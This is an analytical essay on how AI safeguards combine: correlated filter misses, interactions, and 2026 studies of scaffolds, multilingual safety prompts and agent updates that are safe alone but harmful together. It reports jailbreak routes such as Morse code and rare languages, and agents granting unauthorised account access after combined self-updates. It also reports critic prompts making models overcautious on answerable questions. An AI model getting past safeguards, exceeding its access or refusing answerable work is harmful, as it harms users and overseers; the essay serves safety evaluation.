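People who combine safeguards usually make a prediction from the parts, even if they don't calculate it. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests. An output filter, tested on the replies to the same requests with the input filter off, misses 20%. The system blocks a request if either filter flags it, so harm gets through only when both miss:

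$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{input filter misses}) \times P(\text{output filter misses} \mid \text{input filter misses}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the misses are independent, the output filter misses 20% of what the input filter let through, and 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful requests succeed. If it misses 60% of those cases, because what fools one filter tends to fool the other, then 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% succeed. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the results would be:

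| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters miss | 20 | 60 |
| Only the input filter misses | 80 | 40 |
| Only the output filter misses | 180 | 140 |
| Both filters catch it | 720 | 760 |

In both columns, the input filter misses 100 requests and the output filter misses 200. Separate tests of the two filters therefore can't distinguish a system that lets through 2% from one that lets through 6%.

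Separate tests do establish the direction of the combined effect. On a fixed set of requests, adding the output filter can't let through anything that the input filter would have stopped, so the share that succeeds must be between zero and 10%. By the same reasoning, the system can't block fewer legitimate requests than before. This holds only if each filter makes its own decision and either one can block a request. Litvak's two security prompts didn't meet these conditions because both went into one model and changed its single decision, so adding one could make things worse.

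Even a moderate overlap matters. In the right-hand column, the correlation between the two filters' misses is only about 0.33, yet three times as many harmful requests succeed. The relative error grows as the filters improve. If each filter missed 1% of harmful requests and the misses were independent, one harmful request in 10,000 would get past both. With the same correlation as before, 34 would. Multiplying miss rates is therefore least reliable for strong safeguards, where people would most like to use it.

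Filters' misses overlap when some requests are hard for every filter. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and the rest are hard. The input filter misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, while the output filter misses 15% and 65%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if the filters err independently within each group, 4.25% of all harmful requests get past both, more than twice the 2% found by multiplying the overall rates. Requests in Morse code or in languages that are rare in training data, such as Swahili, are plausible hard cases. Bengio and colleagues list both among the methods that have got harmful answers out of models, and a filter built on a similar model might well miss them too.

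The International AI Safety Report recommends layering safeguards, which it calls "defence-in-depth". The 2026 edition describes layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm, and states that together they can offer "much stronger protection". It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which substantially reduce infections in combination though none is fully effective. As with AI safeguards, these measures may not fail independently, because people who refuse a vaccine may also be less willing to wear a mask.

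Bengio and colleagues make a similar claim in the November 2025 update, but they also warn that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several at once. They consider the overall effectiveness of current safeguards uncertain, partly because there are few shared ways to measure it. Neither the update nor the 2026 edition's sections on risk management and technical safeguards reports how often several layers miss the same case. There is therefore good reason to think that layering helps, but little basis for estimating how much.

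The size of an intervention's effect is even harder to predict when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 18%. If each has a 6% chance, it is 46%. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which should improve their chances further. The update reports that sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

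A company can measure the overlap directly by running the output filter on the harmful requests that the input filter missed. Finding enough misses takes many test requests. To get 100 from a filter that misses 10%, testers need about 1,000 harmful requests, and for one that misses 1%, about 10,000. They also have to repeat the test when attackers change their methods.

### Interactions as measurable facts

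The complex-systems argument relied heavily on the fact that ten safeguards can be combined in 1,024 ways. Statisticians who design experiments face the same problem, and they usually start by assuming that only a few effects matter and that most of these involve one factor or a pair. Ten safeguards have 10 single effects, 45 interactions between pairs and 968 interactions among three or more. If the 968 are negligible, the experimenter has to estimate only 56 numbers (the baseline, the single effects and the pair interactions) and can do so without testing most of the combinations.

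A simple mechanism can make the higher-order effects fade. Suppose 8% of replies are harmful and each of three filters halves whatever harm reaches it. One filter alone lowers the rate by 4 percentage points. Two filters leave 2%, but adding their separate effects would give zero, so their interaction is +2 points. All three leave 1%, but adding the single effects and pair interactions would give 2%, so the three-way interaction is −1 point. Each order is half the size of the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the filters' effects add exactly, so there are no interactions.

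The assumption fails completely for other mechanisms. Suppose harm occurs in 8% of an agent's replies when it has a certain permission, a certain tool and a certain piece of information, and never otherwise. If the agent starts with none of the three, adding any one or two changes nothing, so every test of one or two changes looks safe. Adding all three raises the harm rate by 8 percentage points, and that whole effect is a three-way interaction. The invented bank is a two-factor example, because Bob needs both authority and an account. The assumption is therefore more plausible for filters that each remove a share of harm than for changes that each supply one of several conditions harm requires.

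Experimenters can test whether single effects and pairwise interactions are enough to predict how interventions combine. They can fit a model with only those terms, use it to forecast the results of several combinations left out of the fit, and then test those combinations. A large error would show that a higher-order interaction matters or that they chose the wrong scale. Accurate forecasts are reassuring, but they can't rule out a failure that occurs in just one untested combination.

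A randomised trial in real use can measure an intervention's effect even when there is feedback. Suppose the online shop randomly assigns each customer to the old output filter or a stricter one, then counts leaks for three months. The two groups start out alike except for chance differences. If customers with the stricter filter learn to rephrase their requests, that group's total includes any extra leaks that result. The shop can therefore measure the closed-loop effect without knowing how customers responded or estimating a loop gain.

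The trial's result also includes interactions between the filter and the shop's system prompts. If the filter works well with some prompts and badly with others, the result is an average over the prompts, weighted by how often customers encounter each one. That is the right number for deciding whether to give the filter to everyone in the same shop. Someone who wants to use the filter elsewhere needs to know how its effect varies between prompts.

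A trial measures only the responses that occur while it runs, among the people who take part. If customers need six months to learn a way round the filter, a three-month trial will overstate the filter's benefit. A result from shoppers may not hold for patients at a pharmacy. A trial can also miss responses that affect both groups. For example, an employee who hears about the stricter filter might check every refund less carefully.

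### Where the views part

The replies turn the systems view into questions about particular safeguards more than they refute it. Defenders of the strongest version of each of the three views would answer these questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Systems view | Separate effects | Measured interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are interactions? | Often large enough to overturn a separate test | Usually small beside the effect itself | It varies, but single effects and pairs should cover most of it |
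| Can anyone foresee them? | Some, by analysing the whole design; others only through experience | Usually well enough to choose a good safeguard | Not reliably, so test the likely ones |
| Does feedback reverse effects? | It can, long after a test has ended | It more often shrinks them | A long enough trial would find out |
| What does finding out cost? | An analysis of the whole system, repeated as it changes | One test per safeguard | More data and more time |

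The evidence so far supports no general rule about size. The effect of Litvak's second prompt reversed, while the guardrails kept their effects on six models. These results aren't directly comparable, because Litvak combined two safeguards, whereas Naik and colleagues tested each safeguard on several models. A safeguard could easily work well when the model changes but badly when another safeguard is added.

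Experimenters still need foresight, because they can detect an interaction only between things they vary. An experimenter who never thinks to vary the employee's workload won't discover that a filter makes the employee careless. Leveson's kind of analysis can help experimenters decide what to test.

A simple feedback loop that responds to the amount of harm can't turn an intervention's benefit into a harm. When responses depend on the harm itself, a team could therefore trust a separate test of the intervention to show whether it helps or harms. The team could ask for a trial when an announcement might change how much people rely on the system.

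The shop needs about 6,000 replies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 leaks per thousand replies to 2, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes roughly four times as many replies in total, and an interaction half as large takes roughly sixteen times as many. A busy shop could collect that many within weeks. For a harm that occurs once in a million replies, even the two-group comparison would need about 30 million replies in each group to detect the same proportional fall. If the harm is also severe, nobody should wait for enough cases to accumulate, so the evidence has to come from analysis and from tests of milder failures.

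## Whether a safeguard works alike across models and scaffolds

The guardrails that Naik and colleagues built helped all six models, but they were tested in only one scaffold. A safety team will eventually replace the model, rebuild the scaffold or serve customers in another language, so it needs to know whether a safeguard will still work. Several experiments from 2026 repeated one test or one safeguard across many such settings.

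### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models 2,617 test questions in each of four configurations. Discarding faulty records left 60,112 scored answers. He pre-registered the study by publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

The questions came from existing benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions about short passages and tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Another 500 requests, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether the model refuses harmful requests but helps with harmless ones that look harmful. In the last 500, which test sycophancy, a person describes their views and asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it picks the answer that doesn't pander to them. A program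 scored the multiple-choice answers, and a separate model judged the refusals.

In the direct configuration, the question goes straight to the model. ReAct lets the model reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model, the critic, checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Of the three scaffolds, only the critic is a safety intervention, and the other two are ordinary engineering choices.

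With direct questions, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

### How to show that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no difference at all. A small experiment often finds no significant difference simply because it is small, so that result is weak evidence of safety. In a very large experiment, even a very small difference can be significant. Both 0.8-point losses are statistically significant, though few people would redesign a product because of them.

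An equivalence test starts from a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The analyst runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the true effect could be as bad as the lower end of the margin and one for whether it could be as good as the upper end. The analyst concludes that the two conditions are equivalent only if the data rule out both. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

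Gringras set the margin at ±2 pp in advance, as the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The intervals for ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and the critic (−1.37 to −0.28) both fell within that margin. Map-reduce fell well outside it, with a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4.

That margin suits tests in which about a quarter of answers are unsafe. It would be far too wide for the online shop, where 5 replies per thousand leak private data. A rise to 24 per thousand is only 1.9 percentage points, but it means nearly five times as many leaks. Anyone who uses the method elsewhere needs to choose a margin that suits the harm they are measuring.

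### Effects that cancel

The critic lowered scores on the bias test by 7.6 points, raised them by 4.1 on truthfulness and 2.1 on sycophancy, and hardly changed them on refusals. Its average loss is small because these changes nearly cancel when weighted by the number of questions in each benchmark. Only 4 of the 12 scaffold-benchmark pairs met the ±2-point margin.

The critic lowered scores on the bias test mostly by making the models too reluctant to answer. It cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, while the models correctly declined to name anyone slightly more often when it didn't. That reluctance might be acceptable in a hiring tool but would be a serious fault in one that summarises witness statements.

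Effects also differ between models. The table shows the change from direct questioning, in percentage points, over all benchmarks and then, for map-reduce, on the sycophancy questions alone.

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
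| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no valid data |

Map-reduce raised resistance to sycophancy by only 0.4 points overall across the five models with valid data. But on the same questions, Opus 4.6 got much worse and Llama 4 got much better, with a gap of 35.6 points between them.

Scores under map-reduce were easier to predict than the changes from direct questioning. With direct questions, resistance ranged from 11.0% for Llama 4 to 49.0% for Opus 4.6, but under map-reduce all five models scored between 29.8% and 45.8%. A guess of 34% for every model under map-reduce would have been off by at most 12 points. Adding the average change to each model's starting score would have missed by more than 17 points for both Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. This comparison was made in hindsight and covers only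 five models, but it suggests that a heavy scaffold can partly override models' individual tendencies.

Gringras found a similar but weaker pattern across 23 model-benchmark pairs, where higher starting scores tended to go with larger losses (correlation −0.41). He warns that the loss is calculated from the starting score, and that a high score has more room to fall.

He also looked at how the models wrote their sub-questions. Opus 4.6 included the person's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, and Llama 4 did so in about a quarter. When Opus 4.6 included them, it resisted sycophancy only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. This may explain part of the split, but not all, because DeepSeek included such details most often and lost only 4.2 points.

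### The missing answer options

Map-reduce harmed performance most on the multiple-choice tests of bias and truthfulness. Gringras traced 150 runs and found markers of answer options in half of the original inputs, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third, so the workers were answering an open question. The final call received the options and had to fit the workers' answers to them.

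Suppose a passage mentions Robert and Margaret without indicating which was rude, and "not answerable" is one of the answer options. A worker that receives only "Who was rude?" has no indication that it may decline to name anyone. On ambiguous passages like this, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras then repeated 200 of the questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. Adding the options is itself a safety intervention, and its effect ranged from zero to 20 points. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not come entirely from seeing them.

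Part of the 7.3-point loss is therefore a change in what the test measures. Choosing the unbiased answer from a list is a different task from producing one unprompted. In a separate comparison of matched questions, open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy than multiple-choice versions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. The format even changed which model came first on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 with multiple choice to Opus 4.6 with open questions. (A model judged the open answers while a program scored the others, so the gaps reflect the scoring as well as the format.)

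Customers rarely ask a company multiple-choice questions, so the company can't treat the 7.3 points as the additional harm customers would suffer. The figure is more relevant to a system in which the model chooses from a fixed list, such as one that sorts incoming complaints.

A scaffold's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Gringras took the map-reduce chain from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, and set it up so that the workers saw the original question. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with this chain and 28 with Gringras's own version. A developer could have predicted much of this difference by reading what each worker received, without running a benchmark.

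### Half a percent of the variance

According to Gringras, the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The low figure for scaffolds doesn't show that they hardly matter.

Each answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. When about 74% of answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four configurations' average rates differ by a few points, so the variance between them is tiny:

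$$\frac{\text{variance between configurations}}{\text{variance of single answers}} \approx \frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%.$$

This rough calculation comes close to the published figure, which is from a fuller model. Even a scaffold that doubled the share of unsafe answers from 20% to 40% would explain less than 5% of the variance in a comparison with direct questioning. The benchmark explains more of the variance, mostly because some tests are much harder than others. With direct questions, the models passed 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

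The 0.5% also covers only the scaffold's main effect. Effects that differ between models and benchmarks appear in the interactions. The model-scaffold interaction explains another 0.5% of the variance, the scaffold-benchmark interaction 1.5%, and the three-way interaction about 0.8%. Together they explain more than five times as much variance as the scaffold's main effect. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations are 47.5 points apart.

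This is evidence that interactions aren't usually small compared with the effect itself. It isn't decisive, because most of the scaffolds weren't safeguards, and one scaffold that lost part of the question accounts for many of the largest differences.

### Stricter instructions to the reviewer

A second experiment by Gringras comes closer to testing a safety prompt. The scaffold always made four calls to the model, and only the strictness of the review instructions changed. Each of the six models answered 300 of the bias questions and 300 of the truthfulness questions. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to questioning the model directly.

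| Model | Aggressive check for bias, BBQ score | Aggressive check for misconceptions, TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | +4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.3 | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.3 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | +3.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −22.0 | +6.3 |

The effect went in the same direction for every model on both tests, but its size varied greatly, and the two changes for Opus 4.6 are small enough to be chance. An instruction to look hard for bias made all six models worse on a bias test, mainly because they more often answered "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. Four calls with only minimal instructions changed no model's bias score by more than 4 points, so the wording of the instruction caused most of the decline.

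Someone who understood that mechanism could have predicted the direction of both effects. An aggressive check makes a model more likely to abandon its first answer, which helps when the tempting answer is a popular myth and hurts when the correct answer is stated in the text. Predicting the size of the effects would also require measuring how readily each model abandons its answers.

### Weak points of the study

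Gringras worked alone and built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. If Opus 4.6 is excluded from the results, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses from ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. He added the sycophancy questions after noticing that the ones he had registered for that purpose tested factual knowledge.

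The scoring was unreliable in places. An earlier version used keywords to detect refusals, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, another program sometimes counted the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I, and correcting this cut the gap between two toolkits from 48 points to 15. Errors this large are a reason to read some raw answers before concluding that a safeguard works on one system and fails on another.

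The study's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not help with weapons, hacking or deception. Its scaffolds lack the memory and document search that many products use. The large differences between models are probably real, at least on these tests. The near-zero averages are a less reliable guide to other scaffolds of the same type.

### A verification prompt on three models

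The "scaffolds" in the 180-transcript experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues were system prompts designed to change exactly what the researchers scored. One left the model as a plain chatbot. The others told it to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

Three models received 15 medical, legal and technical requests under each prompt. In 12 of the 15, the user had left out something important. Two coders who didn't know which prompt was in use scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. The averages for the 12 incomplete requests were:

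| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the verification prompt, Claude scored at the top of the scale in all 12 transcripts. GPT-4o's average score didn't change, and Llama's was lower than with no special instructions. The prompt raised the average score across the three models by about 0.28, but that figure doesn't describe its effect on any one of them.

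With only 12 transcripts behind each figure, the GPT-4o result is far from showing that the prompt made no difference. The uncertainty is roughly half a point either way, so the prompt may have helped or hurt a little. But a gain as large as Claude's 1.58 is very unlikely, which is enough to show an interaction between prompt and model. The apparent harm to Llama is less certain, because its differences across the four prompts could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.063).

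Vishwarupe and colleagues print a sample conversation, from outside the blinded data, in which GPT-4o follows a verification prompt and earns the full 2 points. So the model can do what the prompt asks, and its flat score may depend on the wording or on the 12 requests. Llama scored zero for user control in all 60 of its transcripts, even when the prompt told it to propose a plan and wait. The interaction may mostly depend on which models follow which instructions. If so, a developer could use a few dozen transcripts to check whether a prompt has any effect on a new model. The experiment had no users, so it could not test whether they would then check answers better.

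### Safety instructions in 16 languages

Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, noticed that some patients learn to talk about their behaviour with great insight but don't change it. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, he looked for something similar in simulated groups of ten AI agents. He gave safety instructions to a varying share of the agents and scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", meaning group behaviour such as suppressing dissent or violating boundaries. He ran 1,584 simulations across four pre-registered studies.

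In the first study, which ran 150 simulations, pathology fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese as more agents were given safety instructions. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire". The effect size was −1.84 in English and +0.77 in Japanese, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group, with a small-sample correction.

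The evidence of harm in Japanese is much weaker than the evidence that the effect differs between the two languages. The p-value of .038 for Japanese implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about 1.5, so the true effect could be negligible. But the effects in the two languages differ by 2.6 units. Even if the Japanese effect were zero, a team that had tested only in English would have expected a large benefit in Japanese and got none.

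The second study ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. The instructions reduced pathology in eight of the languages. Fukui groups the other eight as having "amplification or null effects", so the safeguard did not necessarily backfire in all of them. He suggests that cultural attitudes to authority partly explain the difference, but the support for this is weak, with a correlation of 0.47 (p = .064) with a standard measure of those attitudes, based on 16 data points.

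He then tried to remedy this by telling agents to act as individuals. Conformity stayed above 84%, and the agents given that instruction became the main source of the pathology. In the last study, the benefit in English appeared in all three model families he tested, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. That harm is therefore at best an interaction between the safeguard, the language and the model, and the comparison rests on only 80 simulations.

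The index also combines several behaviours into one number, so a different weighting could change the size of an effect or even its direction. It measures conversation among simulated agents, which may have little to do with harm to a customer. The studies give good reason to repeat a safety test in each language a product serves, but they don't establish how often a safeguard that works in English does harm in other languages.

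### New failures behind a net gain

Even within one setting, a change can fix some answers and break others. Gringras gave the models 500 factual questions about AI as a control. Map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.8 points, yet it changed whether the answer was right in 30.9% of cases.

*The Shadow Self* (January 2026) reports the same pattern for a safety prompt. The prompt removed about 8 percentage points of risky runs but introduced about 5 points of new ones, a net reduction of about 3. If the situations where it helps were half as common in another deployment, and those where it does harm were as common as before, it would remove about 4 points and add about 5. The prompt would then do slight harm overall, even if it worked the same way in each situation.

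A team can look for new failures by comparing results case by case instead of comparing two totals. Some cases will change by chance, so the team should also run the unchanged system twice and count how many results differ. Changes beyond that number are probably due to the prompt change, and the new failures are worth reading individually to see whether they have something in common.

### From an average to one deployment

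A six-model average, like the result of the shop's randomised trial, is useful for decisions about the whole mix it was measured on. For example, a cloud provider could use it to choose a default scaffold for customers who use the six models about equally. A hospital that uses one of those models should look at that model's result, and one that uses a different model has to allow for how much the six results differed.

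A prediction interval does this. If *n* models have an average effect of $\bar{x}$ and their effects have a standard deviation of *s*, the interval for one more model is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

where *t* is about 2.57 for six models and 95% coverage. The results by Gringras give these intervals, in percentage points:

| Scaffold | Average over six models | 95% range for a seventh model |
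|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −6 to +5 |
| Critic | −0.8 | −9 to +7 |
| Map-reduce | −7.0 | −27 to +13 |

The ranges are only rough, because the calculation makes the generous assumption that the six models are a random sample from a bell-shaped population. They are still far wider than the ±2-point margin in the equivalence tests that ReAct and the critic passed. Those tests showed that the average effect is small, but the effect on the next model could still be sizeable. Measuring how much models differ would require testing more models, since adding questions would only narrow the estimate of the average.

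The direction of a safeguard's effect can be easier to predict than its size. Naik and colleagues' guardrails helped all six models, and the aggressive check for misconceptions raised all six scores. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives a 7 in 8 chance that the next model will also improve. That may be too low if the mechanism is well understood, or too high if the next model is very different.

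A fairly small local test can then catch the worst unexpected drops. About 120 questions in each configuration give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 70%, which is what happened to Opus 4.6 under map-reduce. Showing that a change stays within ±2 points would take nearly 8,000 questions in each configuration, or fewer if the same questions are used for both. Most teams that switch models can run the smaller test, and it makes sense to run it in every language they serve.

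## Whether changes that are safe alone are safe together

A team that tests every change can still miss a failure that occurs only when two changes are combined. It may test each change on the old system and then install both, or it may add the second months after the first and never test a request that uses both. The risk is greater with agents that change themselves. Some agents now save notes to memory after a task, rewrite their own prompts and add tools, and these updates stay in place for later tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who call this "harness evolution", looked for updates that passed separate tests but did harm together.

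### Four runs for each pair

Zhang and colleagues run each test on a panel of one user request and two updates to different parts of the agent's scaffold, such as its memory and its tools. The agent handles the request four times: with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. A panel counts only if the original agent is safe and the agent with each update alone is safe and still does the task. If the agent with both updates then breaks a safety rule, the researchers read the record of what it did. They call the result a compositional failure only if the two updates together caused the violation.

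In their invented bank, members of an authorised group may use any account that the agent has on its list. The four runs look like this:

| Updates in place | Bob is authorised | Account is on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Safe |
| Prompt update only | Yes | No | Safe |
| Memory update only | No | Yes | Safe |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Bob gets into the account |

If harm is scored as 1 and safety as 0, two updates that are harmful only together have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the largest possible value when the original system is safe. Testing each update alone on the original system would show an effect of exactly zero for both.

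The updates in the real experiments came from published methods that let agents learn from experience. They were not designed to cause trouble, and there was no attacker. These experiments all used Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model with public weights, and took their requests from three collections of safety tests.

| Benchmark | Panels run | Panels that count | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
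| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Chance could account for some of these failures, because an agent's behaviour is partly random. Suppose an agent broke a rule in 1% of its runs, whichever updates it had. The entry rule would remove the panels where this happened in the first three runs, and about 1% of the remaining panels would show a violation in the fourth run only, which is not far below the rate on Agent Security Bench. Reading the records makes it less likely that chance is mistaken for an effect of combining the updates, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs. A simple control would be to replace the fourth run with a second run of the original agent and count the violations.

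### Why the rates differ

The AgentDojo panels use 60 versions of a single request, in which a bank customer asks the agent to calculate a refund. The experimenters paired a single tool update with one memory update and nine prompt updates. The 22 failures therefore come from at most ten pairs of updates, and one bad pair could have produced most of them.

On Agent-SafetyBench only 11 panels counted, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Agent Security Bench is much broader, with 47 tasks for ten agents in fields such as finance, medicine and system administration. However, Zhang and colleagues also screened the updates for this benchmark before building any panels. They rejected 61 of 235 packages of updates because these had already caused trouble, singly or in the original agent, on the task that produced them. As a result, 91% of the panels counted,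 compared with 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench.

This changes the denominator a great deal. Failures make up 3.7%, 1.1% and 1.4% of all the panels run, so the twelvefold gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks to about threefold. The earlier rates matter more to a team that installs every update that passes a separate test, because it will already have discarded the updates that fail. Neither set of rates is an estimate of how often deployed agents fail, and Zhang and colleagues say they didn't aim to produce one.

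A more careful model might do better by questioning Bob's sudden access, while a more capable one might do worse by working out sooner that the new authority and the new account fit together. There is also evidence of the problem beyond this experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 that found something similar within one part of an agent. In one, individually harmless memories together weakened the agent's safety, and in the other, individually harmless skills together made it perform worse.

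### Failures that need three updates

Three updates give eight combinations, counting the system with no updates. A failure with all three updates counts only if the other seven combinations are acceptable. This happened in 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). A team that tested every pair of updates would have found none of these 18 failures.

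The Agent Security Bench results fit the usual assumption that three-way effects are rarer than two-way ones, since the rate for triples is a third of the rate for pairs. The AgentDojo results fit it poorly, with rates of 10.9% for triples and 14.0% for pairs. But every AgentDojo triple contains the same memory update and the same tool update, so there are only nine different triples, each repeated over 60 similar requests. That is too few to justify dropping the assumption.

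### What a theorem can settle

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to do something forbidden and yet be able to do it together. The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose one agent can read patients' records, another can send email to any address, and the forbidden capability is sending records to outsiders. A single rule links them:

$$\{\text{read records},\ \text{send email}\} \rightarrow \{\text{leak records}\}.$$

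The rule applies only when both capabilities on the left are present. Neither agent can leak anything alone, but a system that contains both can. This example refutes the claim that a system made of safe parts is always safe. Spera admits that logicians and computer security researchers have long known equivalent mathematical results.

The theorem does not establish how often such failures occur. Spera also examined 900 recorded tool-using tasks from two collections and reports that 42.6% contained a step with two or more joint requirements. This figure does not measure how many tasks were dangerous, because a joint requirement can be harmless, as when the travel assistant in his example needs both a price calculation and a visa check to book a flight.

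The framework is more informative about foresight. If someone has written down all the rules, a program can start with an agent's capabilities, add whatever the rules allow, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the forbidden capability is on the final list, the combination is unsafe. This takes little computing time even for long lists of rules. (Spera claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given unsafe combination is minimal, meaning that it becomes safe if any one member is removed. But the same quick procedure can decide it, by running once on the whole combination and once with each member left out.)

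Writing down the rules is the hard part. An analyst would foresee Bob's access only after noting that authorised people can use listed accounts, and a language model may well do things that none of the written rules describe.

The theorem also covers fewer changes than its name suggests. In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so removing one from a safe system can't make it unsafe. The danger comes from giving an agent something new, such as a tool, a permission or a piece of information. Filters that can only block requests don't create this danger. New prompts might, because they can make an agent more willing to do some things and less willing to do others, so they need testing together with other changes even when they look like pure safeguards.

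### Checking combinations as they arise

Ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools already give 1,300 combinations of two or three parts, so Zhang and colleagues built a check that runs when a combination occurs in use.

The check keeps a hypergraph, which is a map whose links can each join more than two points. Each point is a version of a prompt, memory entry, skill or tool, and each link joins a group of versions that might act together. When an update arrives, a program uses the nearby links to propose new groups that include it, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. As the agent works on a task, the program records which versions it uses. Once the agent has used every member of a linked group in the same decision, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

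Zhang and colleagues compared this with checking every action and with two existing methods that retest the agent after an update. SHE retests the whole scaffold, while HarnessLens retests only behaviour that the update seems likely to affect. The table shows total failures across the three benchmarks.

| Method | Failures left, of 43 | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Retest selectively (HarnessLens) | 14 | 17–34 |
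| Retest everything (SHE) | 12 | 77–138 |
| Check linked groups | 3 | 20–33 |
| Check every action | 1 | 80–140 |

Retesting everything left 12 failures because two updates can be in the same scaffold without any test request using both. The new check examined 20% to 34% of actions and stopped 40 of the 43 failures. The map must therefore have contained nearly all the dangerous groups, which is encouraging evidence that a program can predict which parts of an agent will interact.

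It is weaker evidence that a program can recognise such harm, because the safety checker applied the same criterion that the benchmark used to score the agent. Outside a benchmark, a checker has to determine whether Bob should have the money, and it may not have the information to do so.

The check's effect on usefulness is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the agent with no check at all. They describe its usefulness as preserved, and with the check in place it completed 59.2% of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as when a checker examined every action. Each update alone had left the task intact in all of these panels, so either the two updates together or the check stopped the agent in about two out of five of them.

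### Reducing one risk and raising another

A change can be called safe only for the harms that someone measured. For example, the developer of a privacy defence normally tests it for privacy and may never check whether the model has become more willing to help with crimes.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models, each with a defence against one risk. The researchers made 18 of them by applying six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to three small models. The defences' developers had publicly released the other 14. All the defences change the model's weights, so the study doesn't cover filters or system prompts.

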